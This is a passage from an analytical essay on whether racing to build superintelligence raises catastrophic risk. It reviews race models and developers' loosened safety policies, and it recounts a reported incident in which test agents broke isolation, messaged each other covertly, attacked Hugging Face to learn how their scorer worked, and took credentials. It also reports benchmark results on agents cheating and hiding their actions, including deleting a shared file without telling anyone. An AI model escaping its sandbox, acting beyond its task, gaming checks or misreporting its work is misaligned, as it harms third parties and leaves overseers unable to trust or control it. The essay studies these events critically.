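### The argument from shared premises

The remaining claim, that the race argument's own premises imply a danger, can be tested largely by reasoning. Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the fullest case for it in *The Manhattan Trap*. They grant two assumptions made by advocates of racing and work out what else follows, without trying to show that superintelligence is coming or would be decisive. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive strategic advantage, which the paper calls a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are fairly rational, care most about their own survival and understand what superintelligence could do.

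They first argue that losing control would be catastrophic. To be decisive, a superintelligence must be able to overpower a great power's armed forces and get around its nuclear weapons. If its makers lost control of it, it could do the same to them, and they could not expect their own forces to do better than the enemy's. Nuclear weapons do not pose this danger because people have to fire them, whereas much of the military value of superintelligence would come from its ability to act without people.

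They then argue that the same assumption makes losing control more likely. If AI improved gradually, other states could keep up with their own projects, steal what they lacked, or attack the leader's project before it was finished. A decisive lead therefore probably requires a sudden leap, in which one system surpasses every army and every other advanced AI system of its time. An intelligence explosion might produce such a leap. But methods that control today's systems may fail on systems many times more capable, and researchers would have very little time to find new ones. A race makes this worse by drawing people and money away from work on control.

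Katzke and Futerman allow that a country might instead pull ahead slowly, through an accumulation of small gains. They think this is less likely, because the losing side would see defeat coming and could act, and because slow gains tend to spread across borders. Similarly, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI capability as a series of numbered levels, and suggest that a country at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Advancing more slowly and safely makes it harder to gain such a large lead.

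Katzke and Futerman make parallel arguments about war and about power at home. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, China would have good reason to see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres and chip factories with missiles or cyberattacks, hoping to keep the war limited. They see three ways for the United States to avoid this risk, and think none of them helps the case for racing:

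- China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing.
- The United States might hide its project, but the project would need so much electricity, equipment and staff that China would probably notice.
- China might expect to win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

The argument about China's ignorance is incomplete, because an American government might race now for fear that China will understand later. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that either country would attack a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, especially while officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack becomes more likely if one side can see that the other's AI is improving itself rapidly. The risk of war would then be greatest just as the leader was about to win.

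The few people who control a system that could defeat China's army could also use it to defeat Congress, the courts and the police. An American president or company head with obedient robotic forces would be as hard to remove as the foreign dictator Aschenbrenner fears. Katzke and Futerman suggest that, to prevent this, the AI would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. They doubt that anyone could settle those principles properly in a fast, secret project.

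To win, a country has to survive all three dangers. If it had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each (an invented figure), its chance of surviving all three would be only about 73 per cent.

### Does the conclusion follow?

The argument that losing control would be catastrophic is strong, but it also needs the premise that the AI would operate the weapons itself. In Aschenbrenner's account, a state wins with drones, sensors and interceptors that AI designs and robot factories build. A state might own all of these without letting the AI operate them. If it then lost control of the AI, it would not necessarily face its own weapons. Katzke and Futerman do assume that the AI would act autonomously. This assumption seems reasonable for a state in a hurry, since putting people in charge of each weapon would slow it down, but it does not follow from the claim that superintelligence is decisive.

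The argument about likelihood is weaker. Katzke and Futerman say they take no position on how likely loss of control is, and claim only that it is much more likely if superintelligence is decisive than if it is not. But when they sum up, they call the probability "high", which their reasons do not support. If a risk rises from 1 per cent to 5 per cent, it becomes five times as large, but the chance of keeping control is still 95 per cent. Rapid progress might also help with control, since many advocates of racing expect advanced AI to do much of the research on alignment. They can consistently believe that superintelligence will be both overwhelmingly powerful and obedient.

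The argument does rule out treating superintelligence as decisive when China builds it and as an ordinary product when an American company might lose control of it. Trump comes close to this when he holds that whoever wins AI wins but dismisses the safety warnings. Someone who holds both views needs a reason to think that such a powerful system would be easy to control. Advocates of racing can't reply that the AI would be less powerful, because there is only an emergency if the AI would give a decisive advantage.

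The shared premise that superintelligence can overpower any army gives a country more reason to fear both losing control of its own superintelligence and being dominated by a rival's. A government therefore cannot determine from this premise alone which danger is greater.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling it, which leaves a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that threatens human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence instead and either lose control of it or gain a decisive advantage. The United States regards those two outcomes as equally bad. On these figures, a state that cares only about its own survival will go ahead, because a 10 per cent chance of disaster is better than a 20 per cent chance. They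 reply that both countries would be safer still if neither built it, and that each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. Without that trust, the decision depends on the size of the risk. If the chance of losing control were 30 per cent instead of 10, the United States would hold back by the same reasoning.

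## How could a race make loss of control more likely?

Rendall and colleagues claim that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing safe AGI, which gives a developer in a hurry a reason to neglect safety. They expect a race to leave less time for work on alignment, divert people and money from it, encourage secrecy and favour whoever is least careful.

### Time, money and secrecy

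*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the problem of time with two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a standstill to a maximum speed. Safety knowledge advances at its own steady pace, slower than that maximum. The firms face no danger as long as the most capable system stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, they risk a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and the risk tends to grow as the system gets further ahead of safety research.

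Suppose safety research advances half as fast as AI development at full speed. If both start level, then after four years of racing, safety research will have reached only the point that AI development reached after two. Even if development then stopped, safety research would need another four years to catch up, and the danger would continue throughout that time because the systems would already exist. A government that plans to race first and pause later would therefore have to pause for a long time.

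This model assumes that safety research proceeds at the same pace whatever the firms do. If researchers need the newest systems to make progress, as many advocates of racing believe, a race would shorten the time for useful safety research by less than it seems to.

A race can also slow safety research by taking its resources, since a chip running a safety test can't train the next model at the same time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which an industry with fixed resources puts more of them into speed when it splits into more firms. In practice, a race might attract so much new money that safety research grows even while its share falls. That would help only if the safety budget grew at least as fast as the difficulty of making the systems safe.

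Secrecy does harm in several ways. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, and harder for the public to debate the risks. If one laboratory finds a way to detect a deceptive model and keeps it secret, the others have to manage without it. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from catching a laboratory's mistakes.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop for good. In the model, a firm that can hide new capabilities for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more to gain by abandoning restraint. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and the risk eventually outweighs the profit from going further, both stop by a definite point. If news of a stop travels too slowly, they can settle into an equilibrium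 in which neither firm ever stops, neither would gain by changing only its own plan, and disaster is certain.

### The least careful winner

A race could produce a careless winner even if it made no developer less careful. If precautions slow development, developers who take fewer of them have an advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

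Developers who all take safety seriously can still disagree about whether a system is safe. When any one of several people can act alone, the least cautious decides for everyone, a problem called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten developers can each release a dangerous system, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is about 65 per cent. With only two developers, it would be 19 per cent.

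The unilateralist's curse can arise whenever several developers are able to act alone, even without a race. But a race gives them less time to compare their judgments, and if they work in secret, the one about to go ahead may never learn that the others decided to wait.

### Racing to the precipice

Competition can also change how careful developers choose to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model on which much of the later work builds. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, with every value between zero and a maximum *µ* equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

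The larger *µ* is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. When *µ* is large, the teams usually differ so much in skill that skimping on safety changes little. When it is close to zero, the least careful team wins, so every team abandons all precautions.

How much risk a team will take also depends on how much it minds losing. Armstrong and colleagues give a team's own success a value of 1, a disaster a value of 0, and another team's success a value of 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with zero enmity does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of one considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The paper leaves out enmity above one, which would mean preferring a disaster to a rival's victory.

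Under the race argument, no free society can accept domination by a rival, and that view raises enmity. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warn that officials who think this way might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. In the model, higher enmity never makes the race safer and usually makes it more dangerous.

In the simplest case to work out, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Suppose there are *n* equally careful teams, and one lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*.

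1. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*.
2. Winning is worth *s* to the team, and a rival's victory is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The difference is *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*.
3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail by *ε*. This costs it *ε*/*n*.
4. The team keeps cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that figure is 1 or more, the team chooses complete safety.

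With two teams, *µ* = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If *e* falls to 0.5, both teams choose complete safety and the chance of disaster is zero.

Under the same assumptions, the table shows what one of two teams gains and loses by racing when enmity is 1. The figures are rounded.

| Safety levels | Own AI succeeds | Rival's AI succeeds | Disaster |
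|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Own 0.82, rival's 1 | 54% | 33% | 12% |
| Both 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Own 1, rival's 0.5 | 13% | 44% | 44% |

At this level of enmity, a team cares only about the first column. If its rival is fully careful, the team can raise its chance of success from 50 to 54 per cent by trimming its precautions. The rival has the same incentive, and each cut by one team gives the other a reason to cut too. Both end up at a safety level of 0.5, where each has half the chance of success it had when both were fully careful.

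But a team that goes back to full safety while the others don't cuts its own chance from 25 per cent to about 13, while the risk of disaster falls by only about six percentage points. So the model supports the claim that racing can be each country's best choice and still leave all of them worse off, but not the stronger claim that a country would be safer holding back whatever its rival did.

### More teams and more information

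Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know everyone's. With *µ* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

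Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every row, at both levels of enmity. When teams know nothing, this happens because a team's own carelessness can harm it only if it wins. With five teams, it wins a fifth of the time instead of half, so skimping on safety is less likely to harm it, while the advantage it gains by skimping stays the same.

However, adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. With *µ* = 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams gamble under those conditions, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

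In this model, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because they cannot tell whether cutting corners would help. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk. If everyone's capability is public, close races are the dangerous ones. The leader's safety level is then its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To overtake it, the follower would have to drop below 0.3, and its AI would then have less than a 30 per cent chance of working. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, to the follower, so it has no reason to try. If the lead were only 0.1, the leader would cut its safety level to 0.2.

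This result supports the case for racing, because it shows how a long lead can allow for caution, as Aschenbrenner hopes. But the lead in the formula comes from greater capability, so a country that gets ahead by dropping its precautions has not gained this kind of lead.

The model gives less support to the fear that the least careful developer will win a race. When teams know at least their own capability, the most capable team always wins, and it is at least as careful as the others because its greater capability leaves it more room for precautions. A careless winner becomes more likely if developers differ in how much risk they accept or how dangerous they think AI is, but Armstrong and colleagues leave this out of their model by giving all the teams the same attitudes.

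They also assume that a disaster is equally bad for every team, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. A government that expected to survive a disaster in a rival's laboratory would have different incentives.

### Luck, laggards and shared risk

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, whoever has the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, and uses a number called decisiveness to measure how much a lead matters. A state that leads by 0.5 in the score has about a 62 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and about a 95 per cent chance when it is 6.

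More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the Americans and British had a much clearer idea of what a bomb would require, and the United States spent far more on building one. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that hype about rapid, certain progress can add to the risk. Someone who exaggerates how surely extra effort will win the AI race makes cutting corners look more worthwhile than it is.

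Adding luck also changes how information affects safety. When enmity is high, publishing everyone's capabilities makes a very decisive race more dangerous than if each state knows only its own, as Armstrong and colleagues found, but it makes a less decisive race safer. In the main example, the switch comes at a decisiveness of about 6. Fudenberg and Koh's results about secrecy concern a different kind of information. Learning that a rival is close behind can tempt a country to hurry, while seeing that a rival has stopped can allow it to stop too.

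The loser's precautions may matter as well as the winner's, since a laboratory can lose control of a test system without winning the race. Each side then benefits less from its own caution, so both take less care. In the two-team example, the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 75 per cent if both sides' precautions count equally. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a democracy racing an autocracy that cares less about disaster takes fewer precautions than one racing another democracy.

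A race can be more dangerous when a bitter rival is slightly behind than when the two sides are level. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can wait and learn before they use a risky technology. In this model, a bitter rival that is slightly behind may gamble, because cutting corners is its best chance of winning, while a state that is far behind or only moderately hostile does not. The shared risk falls if the bitter rival catches up, so a leader that tries to keep it just behind could make it more reckless.

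In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the threat of disaster does not deter states from racing, however large the disaster. Waiting gives a state no protection from its rival's mistakes, so the disaster counts equally against racing and waiting and does not affect the state's choice. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reaches a different result because each firm can see and respond to what the other does. The firms race when the risk is low and may either race or hold back when it is moderate, but racing is no longer an equilibrium when the risk is high. Fear of losing control therefore makes a country more careful only if its own restraint can change what happens.

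### When safer technology leads to more risk

Even a hurried developer could use better alignment techniques, but they might not solve the problem, because people often respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk. Economists call this risk compensation. A driver with a seat belt may drive a little faster. The belt usually still saves lives, but a driver in a race has more reason to trade the extra safety for speed.

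Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe built a model of how this could happen with AI, which Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains. Suppose a company is willing to release a system with a 10 per cent risk of disaster, and a breakthrough reduces its risk to 5 per cent. The company could keep the improvement, or it could build a more powerful system with a 10 per cent risk and gain an advantage over its competitors. If it builds the more powerful system, the breakthrough has made AI more capable but no safer. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that training AI with human feedback may have had some of this effect, by making companies comfortable releasing more capable models.

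In some versions of the model, a safety breakthrough raises the total risk. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice, because it requires restrictive assumptions about how the breakthrough works and how the race is won. If companies are already building the most powerful systems they can, they can't respond to a breakthrough by pushing performance further, so any safety improvement reduces the risk. Small breakthroughs may therefore help most when developers are already reckless, since developers who had been holding back may offset part of the benefit by building more powerful systems.

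### What if safety does not cost speed?

All these models assume that a developer can get ahead by accepting more danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), for instance, assumes that a winner that observed a moratorium always avoids catastrophe, while a winner that raced avoids it only 85 per cent of the time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing involves trading safety for advantage, citing models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues. Those models show why competitors would make the trade if it were available, but they cannot show that it is available in AI.

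The risk of disaster depends heavily on how much safety precautions slow a team down. If each precaution in Armstrong and colleagues' model slowed a team down by only half as much, the effect would be the same as doubling *µ*. In the example with two teams that know nothing and enmity of 1, the risk would fall from 50 per cent to zero, although the teams would be as hostile as before. If precautions didn't slow teams down at all, no team would have a reason to skip them.

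In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model developers who divide their computing power between safety and performance. A number *θ* (theta), which can vary, determines how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance improves, so a high *θ* means a large "safety tax". In one of their examples, safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them. Suppose a developer in that example has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, or odds of nine to one, and then quadruples the computing power it uses for each. If *θ* is 2, its odds halve and its chance falls to about 82 per cent. If *θ* is zero, its odds double and its chance rises to about 95 per cent. So the extra money that a race attracts could make AI either safer or more dangerous, even if safety research keeps the same share of it.

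The safety tax also affects whether it is wise to help a developer that is behind. Narrowing the gap between competitors encourages them to cut corners when the tax is high, but they can compete closely and remain careful when it is low. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to a single developer brings the risk of disaster close to zero, because that developer can win easily and still spend heavily on safety. But unless the tax is low, a smaller subsidy can increase the risk. A country trying to build a commanding lead might therefore have to pass through a more dangerous period first.

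Safety sometimes improves performance. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were unsafe. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that safer designs can reduce performance but describes one that improves both, in which models write out their reasoning before they answer. This makes the models more capable and lets people check what they are doing. A developer in a race would use this method anyway, but would have much less reason to keep it if a model that reasoned in a form people could not read were faster.

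## Has competition made AI developers less careful?

Since 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic have both publicly given themselves more freedom to depart from their own safety rules, and both referred to competitors when they did so. It is harder to tell whether competition has also led companies to test their systems less well or has caused accidents, because outsiders rarely see how a company decides to release a model or keep an experiment running.

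### Promises and competitors

OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, set out which safeguards a model needs before release if it could contribute to severe harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced that if a competitor "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions for doing so: it would "rigorously confirm" that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's.

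Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. The clause makes some sense for misuse, because OpenAI prevents little by refusing help that a terrorist can already get from a competitor's model. But this reasoning does not apply to loss of control, because a second system that nobody can control adds to the danger from the first. Since the clause is only a permission, it shows that OpenAI wanted room to respond to a less careful competitor, not that it has lowered any safeguard.

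On 24 February 2026, Anthropic gave up more by removing the pause commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards as the company's models became more capable. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment, under which Anthropic had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the commitment covered releasing models as well as developing them. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic confirmed that it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause", and cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

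Anthropic (2026) explained the change in more detail. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed one of the policy's danger thresholds, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The federal government had shown little interest in AI safety, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had judged that protecting a model against theft by the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

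Anthropic also cited the need to keep up with competitors. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes its argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor reported that an executive saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that blaming competitive pressure for the decision is an oversimplification but "doesn't seem wrong".

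Anthropic's argument that a careful developer must keep up, because otherwise a careless one will win, is the race argument on a smaller scale. It also fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team that returns to full safety alone loses much of its chance of winning and reduces the risk of disaster only a little. Anthropic may therefore have been right that a lone pause would achieve little. If so, its decision is good evidence that competition makes safety promises hard to keep, even for a company that wants to keep them. But Anthropic changed the policy before it reached the higher levels where it expected trouble, so the change is not evidence that it trained a model the old rules would have stopped.

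The new policy distinguishes between what Anthropic will do regardless of other developers and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires Anthropic to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and in some cases outside experts must review the report. Anthropic will set public safety goals and grade its own progress, but it says these goals are not hard commitments. People outside the company may therefore learn more about the risks than before but have less assurance that Anthropic will stop if the risks are too high.

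Competition had earlier helped to spread precautions. Within a few months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. Anthropic also built filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons and switched on stricter safeguards in May 2025 at what it considered a reasonable cost, and some other companies introduced similar filters. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". The companies copied one another's precautions while these were affordable, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when it expected the next ones to be much more expensive. This roughly matches the prediction of Jensen and colleagues' model, in which competitors can remain careful as long as the safety tax is low.

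### Shorter tests

In April 2025, The Decoder mentioned recent reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since it released GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI gave a technical reason for testing faster in an announcement that month. It said it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests to match "this faster cadence". Experts would still do slower "deep dives" to check that the automated tests measured the right things.

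A shorter review can be just as good if software does in an hour what used to take people a week. But some evidence takes time to gather however much a company automates. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to learn whether its models could help someone do dangerous biological work. It found that more powerful models are available before such studies finish, so a company that keeps releasing models at that pace is always relying on evidence about an earlier one.

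Quick checks can also mislead. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) described experiments in which it asked models whether they had done anything prohibited during a test. The models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. A person or another system has to go through the record to find out what a model did.

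To show that shorter reviews made OpenAI's models more dangerous, a critic would need to know what longer reviews would have caught. One way to find out is to compare the number of serious faults discovered only after release in models that had long reviews and models that had short ones. The length of the reviews alone is not enough evidence, because they could have become shorter as reviewers got better tools or because managers wanted to release the models sooner.

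### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked another company. An agent is a copy of a model that works on a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards so that the results would show their full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company did not intend to release. A few agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold, also took part.

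The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to exchange messages, got access to the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three outside researchers examined their behaviour for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack.

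Many of these agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they looked for a way to cheat. They wrongly assumed that the automated scorer would check how they had found their answers. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI put more weight on their search for solutions to copy. The attack did not improve their scores. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway, while others refused.

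According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes, obtained passwords, other credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They copied some private test data to a place where anyone could read it. They also took control of a group of research computers inside OpenAI, but OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products. Dario Amodei, who cited the incident when he proposed slowing down, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He thinks a more capable group of agents with the same aims could have caused a catastrophe.

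OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". People could still shut the agents down, and did so once they understood what was happening, so it was not a full loss of control. But understanding it took them a long time. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents that were using such a board and probing the network, and the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the test. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI took the affected service offline, repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents had a new message board the next day. OpenAI did not connect them with the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

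OpenAI does not list haste among the causes. It blames the agents' tendency to cheat, their persistence with impossible tasks, their unauthorised communication and their readiness to adopt one another's goals. It also blames its own safeguards and its slow response to early signs. The company already had a system that monitored what many of its models wrote as they reasoned, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

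METR's investigation could not settle whether competition has made AI developers less careful. It concentrated on about a week of the agents' behaviour and did not cover the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's own investigation or its plans for repairs. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version. METR explains what the agents did, but not why managers and engineers left a known monitor switched off or restarted the tests after two days. A company might have made those choices because it was in a hurry, or because it misjudged what it was seeing despite having plenty of time. OpenAI comes closest to mentioning speed when it promises to keep its safeguards ahead of the risks, including by "pacing capabilities when needed".

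OpenAI later paused a major type of training on the models it was preparing for release and moved staff to security and alignment. In late August its largest planned run of this type was still on hold, and OpenAI said the work had significantly hindered its research. Restraint was still possible despite competition, though OpenAI began this pause only after its agents had attacked another company.

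### Do stronger models cheat more?

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published figures that do not fit the view that developers must always give up safety to gain capability. If that view were right, one would expect the most capable models to behave worst. The company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space on a shared system. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

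Cheating rates ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the strongest models available, and the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete fiercely with each other. Competition alone also cannot explain the differences between models from a single company. Of two versions of Google's newer Gemini 4, Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs and Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent.

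Tests by the British government's AISI also suggest that cheating depends on how developers train a model. Every leading model AISI tested tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests, but according to The Decoder, AISI concluded that this behaviour was "substantially shaped by the specifics of the techniques used to train the model" and not just by the model's capability. Developers can therefore reduce cheating without making their models weaker.

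This could still be consistent with a trade-off between safety and capability. A rich household may have both a larger house and a larger car than its neighbours, yet still have to choose which to spend more on. Similarly, a well-funded company can lead in both capability and good behaviour, but might have moved even faster if it had spent less on preventing cheating.

Cheating is also a fault that customers notice. A business that uses an agent to repair its software does not want the agent to fake the result, so competition for customers gives developers a reason to fix the problem. Developers have less commercial reason to prevent a rare catastrophe that no customer has seen, especially if most of the harm would fall on other people.

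Gray Swan tests released models, but the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was internal and running with reduced safeguards. After the attack, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software that accompany ChatGPT could make its models more than a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure during the same kind of test. A good score for a finished product is therefore weak evidence of how safely a company handles its unreleased models. In a race to superintelligence, the most powerful systems would probably be internal for at least part of the time.

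### What insiders and critics say

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. In a post reproduced in Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also accused them of focusing on beating each other, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

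Coxon had worked on training new models at both companies, so he was in a position to see how they behaved. Speaking out also cost him money. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which is a good reason to think him sincere. But his opening post made a general accusation and named no test that either company had skipped.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was "correct". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) and other news reports featured this reply prominently. Hubinger was answering a different post by Coxon, about whether people who build AI really believe it could kill everyone. He said they do, put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade, and admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence,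 but said the company was trying its best. He confirmed that people at Anthropic fear the technology they are building, but did not agree that the company is reckless. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, said the company had long been open about AI's benefits and risks and was building models with strong safeguards.

Anthropic's outside critics have focused on its decision to drop the promise to pause. According to thezvi, many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and some now consider AI companies' safety promises worthless. Many expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans. These people are judging Anthropic's public conduct, and their agreement doesn't add evidence of what happens inside the company. Anthropic's defence,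 which it gave in February, is that stopping alone would leave less careful developers in the lead.

### Companies or countries?

Almost all of this evidence concerns commercial rivalry. OpenAI's clause applies to any other leading developer, Anthropic complained about competitors in general, and Coxon was describing two companies based in San Francisco. The race argument is about states, and a government that feared China might treat safety differently from a company that feared losing customers. The government could be more careless, because it thinks survival is at stake, or more careful, because it doesn't have to satisfy investors.

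National rivalry may still affect companies indirectly. Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the AI race. Anthropic says American policy has shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and it gave the political climate as one reason for changing its own rules. If fear of China keeps the government from setting common safety standards, each company sets its own and has a reason to weaken them when a competitor does. This is plausible, but some politicians and companies would oppose regulation even if China had no AI industry.

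The American government has no authority over Chinese laboratories, but it could require all American developers to pass the same tests, so that none would fall behind another American company by taking care. Evidence that commercial competition weakens safety is therefore an argument against letting companies regulate themselves. It is an argument against a national race only if the race prevents such rules or puts similar pressure on the government itself.

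### What would show that competition caused a lapse?

The best evidence would be records made at the time. They might show that a company's engineers asked for another month to test a model, and that managers refused after a competitor announced a new product, giving that launch as the reason. If the missing tests would have caught a fault that later did harm, competition would fairly clearly have caused the lapse. Without such records, a researcher could look for a pattern, such as reviews that repeatedly got shorter after competitors' releases and longer when the pressure eased. The researcher would also have to rule out other explanations, including better testing tools and mistakes.

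In the Hugging Face case, useful records would show why OpenAI's monitoring did not cover these tests, why the staff on duty in June let the run continue, and who decided to restart the tests in July. If someone wrote that stopping would delay the next model, the incident would directly support the self-defeat objection. If the people involved had not understood what the agents were doing, it would instead support the worry that developers can lose track of such systems even when nobody is hurrying them.

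Anthropic's February decision comes closer to meeting this standard, because the company itself named competition as a reason for dropping a safety promise. So far, though, the public evidence links competition to a weaker promise but not to an accident. Evidence of what happened when governments gave up safety for speed has to come from older technologies, above all the nuclear programmes of the Cold War.

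## What did rushed Cold War weapons programmes do to their own side?

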